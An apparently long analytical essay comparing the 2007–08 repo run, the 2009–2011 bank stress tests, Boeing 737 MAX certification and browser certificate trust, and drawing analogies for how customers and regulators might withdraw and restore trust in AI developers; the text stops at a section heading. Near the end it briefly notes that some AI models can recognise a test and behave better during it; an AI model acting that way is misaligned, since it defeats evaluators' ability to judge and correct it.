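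In mid-2007, repo from these lenders funded just $196 billion of the $5.2 trillion of US securitised bonds without government backing, or about 4%. Asset-backed commercial paper, another kind of short-term debt secured on pools of loans and bonds, funded about 23%. By early 2009, repo lending against such bonds had fallen by $182 billion, to $14 billion. Over the same period, asset-backed commercial paper shrank by $662 billion, and the lenders cut their holdings of securitised bonds by $570 billion. Repo accounted for about 13% of this combined $1.4 trillion decline. The timing is also evidence against a central role for repo. Asset-backed commercial paper began to shrink in the summer of 2007, but cash lenders kept increasing their repo loans against securitised bonds until Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008.

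Haircuts hardly rose in this part of the market. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that haircuts on corporate and securitised bonds rose from 3–4% to 5–7%. Copeland and colleagues found much the same in tri-party repo, in which a clearing bank holds and values the collateral for both sides. In their daily data from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which begin in July 2008, the typical haircut on the weakest class of collateral rose from 5% to 7%, and the haircut on US government bonds didn't change. In bilateral repo, where the two sides handle the collateral themselves, Copeland and colleagues found large increases like those Gorton and Metrick found. After Lehman's bankruptcy, the haircut on subprime collateral was over 40 percentage points higher in bilateral than in tri-party repo.

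The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade association for the bond and repo markets, objects that Gorton and Metrick drew conclusions about all repo from an unusual part of the market. It points out that they have no data on US government bonds and ignore the tri-party evidence, and that about 80% of the collateral in European repo was government debt. It adds that repo kept working when unsecured lending between banks largely dried up. ICMA has an interest in the matter, because Gorton and Metrick's work encouraged regulators to consider compulsory minimum haircuts, but its objection about unrepresentative collateral is sound. It overstates the case when it says the data cover only complex securitised bonds. The data also include corporate bonds, on which haircuts barely moved, and this supports ICMA's point that the run was narrow.

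Later research partly supports both sides. *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response* (Gorton, Laarits and Metrick, 2020) found that the size of the haircut on particular collateral was related to how likely borrowers were to bring it to the emergency lending programmes of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. This is good evidence that the haircuts caused a real shortage of funding, which borrowers tried to cover with public money, but it doesn't establish how much private lending had disappeared.

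*Repo Over the Financial Crisis* (Copeland and Martin 2021) uses data on both the bilateral and the tri-party markets. In the second half of 2008, repo against US government bonds fell by $472 billion and repo against everything else fell by $328 billion. Fear of bad collateral can't explain why most of the fall was in repo against the safest kind. Lending also didn't fall more at the dealers that looked more likely to fail. Copeland and Martin attribute much of the decline to dealers cutting back as intermediaries in the government bond market, and they kept this conclusion in the published version (Copeland and Martin 2025). They accept that borrowing against lower-quality assets became harder in both markets.

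Two separate datasets show that bilateral haircuts rose, but on this evidence the rise probably wasn't the main way the financial system lost its funding. Gorton and Metrick's broader claim, that short-term lenders abandoned securitised bonds, holds up better. Lenders did so across repo, commercial paper and direct holdings, and most of them withdrew their funding rather than raising haircuts.

Damage to a few firms can also be severe even when the total is small. Private-sector collateral backed nearly half of what Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup borrowed from money market funds, according to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, while some other dealers had borrowed almost nothing from the funds against it. The dealers that relied most on this collateral later borrowed the most from the Federal Reserve.

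### Lehman's last week

The collapse of Lehman Brothers shows how little warning a borrower may get. Copeland and colleagues' figures cover Lehman's tri-party repo in September 2008. The margin gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the average margin Lehman faced and the average for other large dealers.

| Date | Investors lending to Lehman | Margin gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | 69 | −0.03 |
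| 8 September | 69 | 0.03 |
| 9 September | 63 | −0.03 |
| 10 September | 50 | 0.48 |
| 11 September | 48 | 0.66 |
| 12 September | 41 | 1.11 |
| 15 September (bankruptcy) | 16 | 4.11 |

On 9 September, six days before it went bankrupt, Lehman was borrowing on the same terms as its rivals. Its margins then rose slightly, mostly because lower-quality securities made up a growing share of its collateral. Meanwhile, the value of the collateral it had posted fell by 12% between 9 and 10 September and by 26% between 11 and 12 September.

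Some of this happened because Lehman was deliberately shrinking part of its business and its hedge fund clients were moving to other dealers, taking their securities with them. But lenders were also leaving. Fidelity, a large fund manager, asked for its overnight loans back on 12 September, and the number of investors fell by more than a third within four days.

Copeland and colleagues also checked whether tri-party lenders reacted to smaller changes in risk at 14 other dealers, measured by the price of insurance against each dealer's default. Changes in that price had almost no effect on margins and no clear effect on how much the dealers borrowed. Lenders apparently ignored moderately bad news about a dealer and then, in Lehman's case, withdrew within days.

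### Demanding more protection or refusing to deal

During the run, dealers in the bilateral repo market mostly kept lending but demanded more protection. Cash investors in the tri-party market kept their terms nearly unchanged, then refused to lend against certain types of bond or to particular borrowers.

Part of the reason may be that dealers could negotiate each loan. In tri-party repo, lenders set haircuts in standing agreements that they seldom revised, so refusing was easier than renegotiating. Krishnamurthy and colleagues mention this explanation, which comes from a model by other economists. Money market funds had another reason to refuse, because regulations limit how many hard-to-sell securities they may own. A fund that ended up with a mortgage bond could get into trouble even if the haircut protected it from a loss. Dealers, by contrast, trade such bonds as part of their normal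 business.

For AI, the analogue of demanding more protection would be a customer continuing to use a developer's product under tighter limits. A software company might have enough engineers to review ten of a coding agent's changes a day. If it reviews one change in twenty, it can accept 200 changes a day. If an incident leads it to review one in ten, it can accept only 100. Its review capacity works like the dealer's equity, so doubling the required protection halves its use of the agent. The developer would lose revenue but keep a customer who could tell it what evidence would loosen the limits.

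Refusing to deal would look more like Lehman's last week. A customer might revoke the agent's passwords, a government department might remove the developer from its list of approved suppliers, or an insurer might exclude the developer's products at renewal. A developer that judged its standing by the terms its customers accepted might see nothing wrong until customers began closing their accounts. If the comparison with repo holds, customers with their own security engineers and negotiated contracts would tend to ask for more protection, while small firms on standard terms would tend to leave, though this is a guess based on one market.

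It also matters whether the relying party refuses one type of product or one supplier. Money market funds stopped taking securitised bonds from nearly every dealer, but lent most dealers more against government-backed collateral than before. Similarly, a company might ban unsupervised agents from all developers but keep its chatbots. A careful developer would then lose business along with the careless one, and its good record might not help. By contrast, Lehman's lenders pulled back from every kind of collateral it offered, including government bonds. A customer doing the same would drop everything one developer sells, even a translation tool unrelated to the incident, and would probably take the work to a competitor.

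The haircut spiral carries over less well to AI. When one lender's caution forces a dealer to sell bonds, the sale lowers the price that every other lender could get for the same collateral, which makes those lenders less safe. A customer that halves its use of an agent doesn't make the agent more dangerous for anyone else. A weaker loop could form if customers took each other's departures as evidence that the agent was unsafe, or if they all demanded outside tests at once and the few third-party assessors couldn't keep up. A developer could break that loop by producing convincing evidence of safety, whereas a dealer in a haircut spiral may have to keep selling even when everyone agrees that its bonds will eventually pay in full.

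## The bank stress tests of 2009–2011

By early 2009, the panic in short-term lending had left investors unsure which large American banks could survive a deep recession. US regulators responded by examining 19 of them at once and publishing the results. European authorities published similar tests in 2010 and 2011, but some banks that passed needed rescuing within months. These tests are a useful comparison for AI because outside examiners were trying to restore trust in companies whose own statements investors no longer believed.

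### How the American test worked

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a bad economy and how much capital it would have left. Capital is the bank's own money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) explains that the 2009 test was compulsory for every US banking group with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2008. These 19 groups held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

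Each bank had to project its losses and revenues for 2009 and 2010 under two scenarios. The milder one followed the average of professional forecasts. In the harsher one, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, house prices fell by 22% that year and another 7% the next, and unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. The regulators put the chance of unemployment that high at roughly 10%, based on the past accuracy of forecasts. They said they didn't intend the harsher scenario as a worst case. Banks with at least $100 billion of trading assets also had to estimate their losses from a market shock like that of late 2008.

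The banks made the first estimates themselves. Regulators gave them a range of loss rates for each kind of loan, such as 21–28% over two years for subprime mortgages, and a bank that wanted to use a different rate had to supply evidence. More than 150 supervisors, examiners, analysts and economists then questioned the estimates, compared the banks with each other and calculated their own benchmarks. In *Stress Testing Banks*, Bernanke (2013) conceded that completely independent estimates had not been possible in that first round.

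To pass, a bank had to finish 2010 with common equity (ordinary shareholders' money) of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. A broader measure of capital, Tier 1, had to reach 6%. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and common equity of 50, and in the harsh scenario it loses 60 and earns 35. Ignoring tax and dividends, it ends with

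50 − 60 + 35 = 25

It needs 40, so it has to find another 15 in advance.

The regulators published the results on 7 May in a companion paper, also called *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). They estimated that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion in the harsh scenario, including 9.1% of their loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten banks were short of common equity, by a combined $185 billion on end-2008 figures but only $75 billion after counting recent earnings and capital the banks had since raised or arranged. Citigroup accounted for $87 billion of that $110 billion reduction, partly through an offer to exchange other shares for common stock.

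Anyone could look up an individual bank's results. Bank of America stood to lose $22.1 billion on ordinary mortgages and $19.1 billion on credit cards, and it needed $33.9 billion more capital. American bank examiners normally keep such findings secret. The Federal Reserve said it published these results because it thought openness would do more to reduce uncertainty.

The ten banks had 30 days to write a plan for raising the money and six months to carry it out. The Treasury promised to buy shares that could later convert into common stock if private investors didn't supply enough. This backstop, a commitment to cover a shortfall that an examination reveals, allowed regulators to announce that Bank of America was $34 billion short without making people think it was about to fail.

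### What investors learned from it

Investors might have known all this already. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, looked for an answer in share prices. They compared nine banks that turned out to have a shortfall with nine that didn't, leaving out GMAC, which had no publicly traded shares. For each bank they calculated

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

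The prediction was based on how the bank's shares had moved with an index of financial companies between July 2006 and June 2007, before the crisis. A large abnormal return over the three days around an event suggests that investors learned something specific to that bank.

The first announcement of the test, on 10 February, had no clear effect. Between 23 and 25 February, the Treasury published the terms on which it would provide capital, and Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks. Shares in the banks that later proved to have shortfalls rose strongly, while shares in the others hardly reacted. Investors had evidently worked out which banks were weak more than two months before the regulators named them.

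When the results came out, the weak banks' shares rose again because the total shortfall was $75 billion, less than the $100–200 billion analysts had expected. To check this explanation, Peristiani and colleagues used each bank's share-price reaction in February as a measure of the shortfall investors expected. After this adjustment, banks with larger shortfalls had lower returns. Investors had known which banks were short of capital, but not how large the shortfalls were.

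The sample was small, and shares in weak banks may have become more sensitive to general market news than they were in 2006, in which case a good day for all banks would look like special news about the weak ones. It is also hard to separate the effect of the information from that of the backstop. The biggest difference between the two groups' share returns came in February, when the government had made promises but published no loss estimates. But the price of insurance against default fell further after the results. Relative to the stronger banks, it fell for the weak banks by 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points in February and by 0.59 points after the results, so lenders seem to have valued both the backstop and the information.

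*Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan 2011) concludes that the test quelled the panic, provided one accepts that the panic was mainly about a lack of information. Bernanke calls the test "one of the critical turning points in the financial crisis" and says it gave investors credible information about future losses. He was judging his own institution's work, and he also lists the emergency loans, debt guarantees and expanded deposit insurance then in place. The event study is good evidence that investors learned something, but it can't show how much of the recovery the test caused.

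Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner used a method that doesn't let one bank's gain cancel out another's loss, and found that later US tests also produced new information. *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks*, which covers 2009 to 2019, reports that rating agencies disagreed less about banks after the US results came out.

### The European banks that passed

European supervisors ran a test in 2009 but kept the results secret. They published the results of the next test in July 2010. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors, which coordinated that test, reported in its *Press Release on the Results of the 2010 EU-wide Stress Testing Exercise* (2010) that only seven of 91 banks fell below the pass mark of 6% Tier 1 capital. The results depended partly on €197 billion that governments had already put into the banks.

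Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed* reported that Allied Irish Banks was among the banks that only just passed. Bank of Ireland also passed, and both banks needed rescue soon afterwards.

A new body, the European Banking Authority, ran the 2011 test and announced that eight banks had failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion (European Banking Authority, 2011). Banks could count capital they raised up to the end of April, and many had hurried to raise it, so the small shortfall doesn't prove that the test was soft.

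Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, did very well in the stress test, and only eight banks did better. FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test* gives its core capital ratio as 12.1% before the stress and 10.4% after it, against a pass mark of 5%. A column reposted by Value Investing World (2011) says Dexia took a government bailout 86 days after the results, and calls the exercise "a charade".

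The European Commission defended the test by saying that government debt markets had deteriorated since July (Agence Europe, *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia*, 2011). This defence is weak because critics quoted by SBS had complained when the results appeared that the scenario left out a government default, even though many people expected Greece to default.

Dexia might have passed even under a harsher scenario. Dexia (2011) reported risk-weighted assets of about €141 billion, so it would have taken roughly another €7.6 billion of losses to bring its capital ratio down from 10.4% to the 5% pass mark. A run can bring down a bank that has plenty of capital, and neither the American nor the European test measured that danger directly. American banks could borrow from the Federal Reserve and issue debt with a government guarantee, so a test of capital alone missed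 less of the risk there.

### Which differences mattered

| | US, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Harsh scenario | Deep recession, plus a market shock for the biggest traders | Recession, plus a shock to government debt | Recession, without a government default |
| Examiners | One joint team of federal regulators | National supervisors, with central cross-checks | National supervisors, with central coordination |
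| Published for each bank | Losses by type, capital needed | Losses, capital, government debt holdings | Capital, government debt holdings |
| Banks that fell short | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Source of capital if investors refused | US Treasury, promised in advance | National governments | National governments |

Disclosure probably wasn't the main difference. From 2010 the Europeans published each bank's results and its holdings of government debt. Outsiders could use this data to apply their own harsher scenarios, which made it more useful than the pass marks.

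The American test was more independent of the banks than the European ones, though both relied on information the banks supplied. American examiners could compare all 19 banks under the same assumptions and challenge estimates that looked too optimistic. In Europe, 20 national authorities took part in the 2010 test, and each had reasons to avoid embarrassing its own banks. Participation was also looser in Europe. Helaba, a German bank, withdrew from the 2011 test because it disagreed with the method, according to Agence Europe's *Barnier says stress tests are earnest and credible*.

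The scenario and the backstop probably mattered more, and they were connected. The European Banking Authority (2011) could only recommend that national supervisors ask the failing banks for a plan within three months. Some governments that would have to rescue the banks were close to default. If European regulators had tested for a government default, they might have revealed losses that nobody had the money to cover.

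### Why a government with money can reveal more

*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) models this connection. Adverse selection can freeze lending, because strong banks may refuse to borrow at an interest rate that reflects the risk of lending to weak ones. Disclosure solves that problem, but it also lets depositors identify which banks to run from.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. There are 80 strong banks and 20 weak ones, and each could borrow 100 to make an investment that pays 108. Strong banks always repay, but a weak bank has old losses and repays only half the time. A lender who can't tell them apart breaks even by asking for

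100 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 111

No strong bank will pay 111 to earn 108, so lending stops. If the government names the weak banks, the 80 strong ones can borrow at 100 and gain 8 each, or 640 in total. But depositors run on the 20 weak banks, which have to sell assets in a hurry. If each run destroys 40, the damage is 800, and the government would have done better to say nothing.

Suppose the government can guarantee the weak banks' deposits, and the taxes that fund the guarantee cost the economy 10 per bank. The cost of disclosure then falls from 800 to 200, well below the gain of 640. For a government with weak finances, the same guarantee might cost 35 per bank, or 700 in total, and disclosure would again do more harm than good.

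A government usually doesn't know how many weak banks a stress test will reveal. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues show that a cautious government with little money may therefore avoid revealing which banks are weak and subsidise lending to all of them. On average, it can spend more than a richer government, which risks a tough test and often doesn't need to pay for a rescue.

They cite Europe as evidence, since the European Central Bank carried out a much more rigorous review in 2014, after Europe had created shared financial backstops. This fits the theory, but the examiner had also changed, and a central authority with less reason to protect national banks might have been tougher anyway.

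Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta's *Transparency in the Financial System* considers when a regulator should disclose what it knows about individual banks' health. In the paper's model, banks depend on short-term loans that lenders must keep renewing. To simplify, suppose lenders renew only if they think a bank is at least 80% likely to be sound. In calm times, 90% of banks are sound, so without disclosure every bank gets its loans, and naming the weak ones would only cause runs on them. In a crisis, the share drops to 70%. Without disclosure, lenders would then abandon every bank, but identifying the sound ones saves them. A regulator should therefore disclose more in a crisis than in calm times.

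If regulators publish details only in bad times, people will learn to treat publication itself as bad news, so a regulator who sees trouble coming is tempted to withhold them. Bouvard and colleagues conclude that this can lead to too much secrecy and make a crisis more likely. A binding rule made beforehand would remove the temptation.

The case for publishing less in calm times is weaker for AI, because a struggling bank may recover if lenders leave it alone, but a faulty safety filter won't fix itself. But the temptation to keep quiet is just as strong. If a regulator orders outside tests only when it is worried, customers may treat the order as a reason to leave.

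### A backstop for an AI developer

Giving a bank $10 billion closes a $10 billion capital shortfall, but an AI developer with a faulty model needs other kinds of help as well as money.

An insurer, an industry fund or a government could promise to pay customers' claims. In the earlier illustration, a customer with $10 million at risk gave up an agent that earned it $1 million because the customer's expected loss had risen to $2.3 million. If a fund covered 80% of losses, the customer's expected loss would fall to about $470,000 and it would keep using the agent. But the customer would then have only $2 million at risk, too little to justify a $1 million check. The total expected loss would still be $2.3 million, more than the agent earns, so the fund would stop a run by subsidizing the use of a product that might be unsafe.

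The US Treasury's promise came with an examination, and an AI fund could work the same way. The fund might cover a product for a few weeks while third-party assessors test it, then extend the cover only if the product passes. Making the developer pay the first part of any claim would also give it a reason to find faults early.

The second requirement is the authority and practical means to suspend a model. An examiner who can't act on a dangerous fault is in much the same position as a government that can't afford to rescue its banks, and has a similar reason not to look closely for problems. A developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can reliably recall one that people have already downloaded. It would also help to have measures short of a full shutdown, such as barring agents from live systems while leaving the chatbot running, and to announce in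 advance which findings would lead to which measure. Bank investors were relieved in February 2009 partly because they learned that a bad stress test result would not lead to nationalization.

Suspension is hard to order if a hospital or a tax office can't work without the model. A fallback supplier would make it easier, but only if customers had already tested the switch and the supplier had enough capacity to serve them all. Keeping that capacity idle costs money. The fallback would also be of little use if the second model had the same fault, or if the second supplier was reselling the first one's model.

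Even all of this together would leave much of the harm unrepaired. Compensation doesn't make stolen data secret again, and suspending a model doesn't take back dangerous instructions it has already given someone. The people harmed may never have had a contract with the developer. A backstop also wouldn't show why a model misbehaved. The American regulators could tell Bank of America how much capital it needed to raise, but an assessor who doesn't understand a model's fault can't tell the developer how much work a fix would take, or whether one exists.

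## The Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes

The American stress test worked partly because investors trusted the examiners more than they trusted the banks. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, lost trust along with the company. Two nearly new planes crashed, Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world had let the plane fly largely because of the FAA's certification. After the second crash they stopped relying on it, and some took years to accept the plane again.

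### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

US law allows delegated certification, in which selected Boeing employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a new airliner's design meet the agency's rules. The FAA keeps some decisions for itself and is supposed to supervise the rest.

In 2019 the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes delegating approvals to manufacturers as normal practice around the world and not unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stays involved. But the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the MAX approvals to Boeing, and the office supervising the company was short of experienced engineers. The office knew too little about one new piece of software to judge independently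 whether Boeing had tested it properly.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who replied had perceived "undue pressure", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and it is harsher than the joint review, but much of it is based on Boeing's own emails and test records.

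### What Boeing didn't pass on

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and placed differently, which makes the plane less stable in some conditions. MCAS corrected for this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor measuring the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down during an ordinary climb, then do it again after the pilots had corrected it. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

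Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no study supporting the FAA guidance behind the four seconds. Boeing had evidence against it. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and the rules didn't oblige it to.

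In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. Boeing didn't redo its analysis of possible failures. That June, a delegated employee raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the employee didn't pass them on to the FAA.

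Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. If the FAA had required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane, and Southwest had 200 on firm order. According to the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". But concealment explains only part of what the FAA missed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had received some information about MCAS, but in fragments that went to separate groups, so nobody could easily see what the whole system did.

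After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA each reviewed this history and concluded that Boeing had broken no certification rule. If they were right, the certificate reliably showed that the plane complied with the rules, but not that it was safe. An AI developer could be in the same position after truthfully reporting that it had followed every step of its safety framework.

### An estimate of fifteen more crashes

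In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which it expected to reach 4,800 planes. It let the MAX keep flying anyway, because it had reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and expected a software fix by July 2019.

A rough calculation shows why flying the planes until the July fix may have seemed tolerable. If 4,800 planes each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes is one per 9,600 plane-years. The fleet was below 400, so it would fly about 200 plane-years before July. On these figures, the chance of a crash before the fix was about 2%, or perhaps 5% allowing for the years it would take to build the full fleet, but the second crash came after three months.

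The estimate depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly when MCAS misfired. The House report describes three flights on which MCAS misfired. Two crashed, and on the other, the day before the Lion Air crash, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat worked out what to do. Three flights are too few to give a reliable rate, but these outcomes would be very unlikely if only one pilot in 100 responded wrongly. When the FAA estimated the danger after the first crash, it was still relying on the kind of assumption about pilots that had failed.

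### Three days in March 2019

Regulators normally certify the planes that their own country's manufacturers design. Other countries then accept the certificate after a lighter review called validation, which saves them from repeating years of work. They also usually wait for the original regulator (the FAA, for American planes) to decide whether a plane has become unsafe.

China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the day after the Ethiopian crash, while the FAA was still saying it lacked the data to justify doing the same. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 12 March, and Canada on 13 March. The FAA grounded the plane later that day, after evidence emerged that the two crashed flights had behaved alike. Before then, Boeing's chief executive had assured President Trump that the plane was safe.

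The foreign regulators grounded the plane before anyone had established the cause of the second crash. Their decision fits the earlier arithmetic about checking. An unnecessary grounding would cost airlines money for a few weeks, while a third crash could kill more than 150 people. Nobody could check the software in a day or two, so it wasn't safe to rely on the FAA's word at all. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* later called the joint review's findings a blow to the FAA's "long-established primacy" among regulators.

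Authorities grounded the MAX but let older 737s keep flying, since those didn't have the MAX's MCAS software. Distrust spread much less than it did in the run on repo, when lenders marked down even bonds that had no mortgages in them. Regulators could limit the grounding to the MAX because they knew which planes had MCAS. An AI customer often can't tell which of a developer's models share training data or a safety filter with the one that failed.

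### What each authority wanted

The FAA's review lists reliance on a single sensor and repeated MCAS commands among the safety issues. Boeing rewrote the software to compare both sensors, switch MCAS off if they disagreed, and let MCAS act only once per event, with less force than a pilot could apply. The FAA also required airlines to reroute some wiring, test the sensors on every plane, and fly it without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. FAA pilots flight-tested the new design between 29 June and 1 July 2020.

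In April 2019, EASA gave the FAA four conditions. EASA would approve the design changes itself instead of delegating approval to the FAA, and it would conduct its own broader review. It also wanted a sufficient understanding of both crashes and proper training for crews. Its pilots flew the plane in September 2020. China likewise asked for approved design changes, retrained pilots and clear findings about the accidents, and held its own test flight in August 2021.

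| Authority | Stopped flights | Allowed them again | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | Approved changes in December 2021; passenger flights resumed 13 January 2023 | 46 months |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 22 months |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | 22 months |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 20 months |

EASA's independent review kept the MAX grounded in Europe for about ten weeks after the FAA's approval, and EASA then approved nearly the same plane. It added a way for crews to silence a false stall warning and temporarily restricted the use of the autopilot on some precision approaches. Airlines and passengers could give little weight to the FAA's second approval by itself. EASA's agreement was worth more, even if its review duplicated the FAA's work, because EASA had just overruled the FAA.

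China's delay is harder to interpret. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a rival airliner, so distrust of Boeing may explain only part of the delay. Europe also had a commercial interest because of Airbus, but Canada had less to gain and took about as long as EASA.

One safety improvement is still pending. In 2022, Congress required the whole MAX fleet to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false warnings, but tied the deadline to approval of the largest model, the MAX 10. The FAA certified that model in October 2026, which triggered the new requirements (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

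### Giving authority back in stages

A plane's design needs a type certificate, and each plane needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. Boeing used to issue the airworthiness certificates on the FAA's behalf. The FAA took that job back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787, a larger jet with its own production problems, in 2022.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, though nobody died. The FAA grounded similar planes for 20 days and limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. The cap was a graded penalty, like a repo lender raising a haircut, because Boeing could keep selling planes but only as many as the FAA trusted its factories to build safely.

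The blowout also exposed a weakness in the earlier penalty. By then FAA inspectors, rather than Boeing, had been issuing every MAX's airworthiness certificate for four years, so the FAA itself had approved the Alaska plane. Bolts that should have held the panel were missing, but the cabin wall had hidden the fault weeks before the final inspection, so the inspectors couldn't find it.

From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates. Their findings were similar, and on 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could resume issuing all the certificates (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, Associated Press). Inspectors will stay in the factories but focus on finding defects earlier in production, which is a sensible response to the missing bolts.

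Alternating weeks let the FAA compare Boeing's inspectors directly with its own. If Boeing's had kept finding fewer faults, the FAA would have had reason to think them too lenient. Boeing was delivering about 40 of its 737s a month, so each side probably checked around 200 of them. That is enough to reveal habitual carelessness, but it would probably miss a rare danger. If one plane in 1,000 had a fatal fault, there would be an 82% chance that a batch of 200 contained none.

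The production limit has also risen in steps. In May 2026, Boeing got approval to build 47 planes a month (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in October that the company had yet to show it could sustain that rate and would need into 2027 to do so. In late November, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from a new 737 assembly line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). More than seven years after the second crash, the FAA has returned much of Boeing's authority but still controls how fast it can expand.

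Airlines returned to the MAX sooner. Cancellations and other reductions exceeded new MAX orders by 136 in 2019 and by 529 in 2020, when the pandemic also cut air travel, but in 2023 Boeing added 883 net orders. This is weak evidence of restored trust, because an airline that wants a plane of this size has only one other large supplier, Airbus, which has a long waiting list.

### Repairing trust in something that keeps changing

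Boeing won back trust by letting outsiders inspect its product again and again, but this would work less well for an AI developer. Boeing had two separate problems. MCAS was a design fault present in every MAX, while the missing bolts were a mistake in building one plane. A dangerous AI model is more like MCAS because every copy is identical, so inspecting copies one by one would achieve little beyond confirming that each customer has the right filters switched on.

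Regulators kept the design of MCAS fixed while they tested it, but AI developers rarely keep a design fixed for that long. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and the American grounding of the MAX lasted about eight times as long. The US government can take a model off the market, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but the developer may replace the model before anyone finishes a review on that scale.

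Aircraft designs also change after they are certified. The MAX was the latest version of a design first certified in 1967, and FAA rules required Boeing to reassess only the parts it changed and the areas those changes affected. MCAS became dangerous through a late change that the safety analysis was never updated to cover. Regulators eventually insisted on fresh evidence for the new version, and AI customers could ask for the same. A hospital might stay on one tested model and move to the next only after an assessor had repeated the important tests. In the meantime, it would be using an older model, possibly with known weaknesses, while its rivals moved to newer ones.

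The alternating-week arrangement may carry over better because it tested how well Boeing checked its own work, which matters even when the product changes. A developer and an outside assessor could separately grade the same safety tests for several releases and publish how often they disagreed. They could compare thousands of results in a week, whereas Boeing and the FAA needed ten months to get through a few hundred planes. But thousands of results from one model are still evidence about only one design, and both graders could miss a danger that neither had thought to test for. Unlike aircraft, some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it.

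## How browsers withdraw trust from certificate issuers

The FAA worked out its penalties for Boeing after each accident. Browser makers deal more often with failures by certificate issuers, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. They now withdraw trust from these issuers in stages, on dates they publish in advance.

### What a web certificate is

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor on the network. The site presents a certificate, a file that ties a domain name such as example.com to a public key. The bank keeps the matching private key, and nobody can complete the connection without it. A certificate authority, or issuer, signs the certificate after confirming that the applicant controls the domain.

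Each browser relies on a list of trusted issuers called a root store. An issuer uses its root certificate to sign intermediate certificates, and uses those to sign the certificates of individual websites. To check a website, the browser follows the signatures back to a root on the list. Visitors almost never examine the certificates themselves, much as repo lenders took bonds without studying them.

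The weakness is that any issuer on the list can sign a certificate for any domain. A bank that picks a careful issuer is still exposed to the careless ones. Suppose a browser trusts 50 issuers, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

and a single breach could be enough to impersonate every site on the web.

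### DigiNotar's collapse

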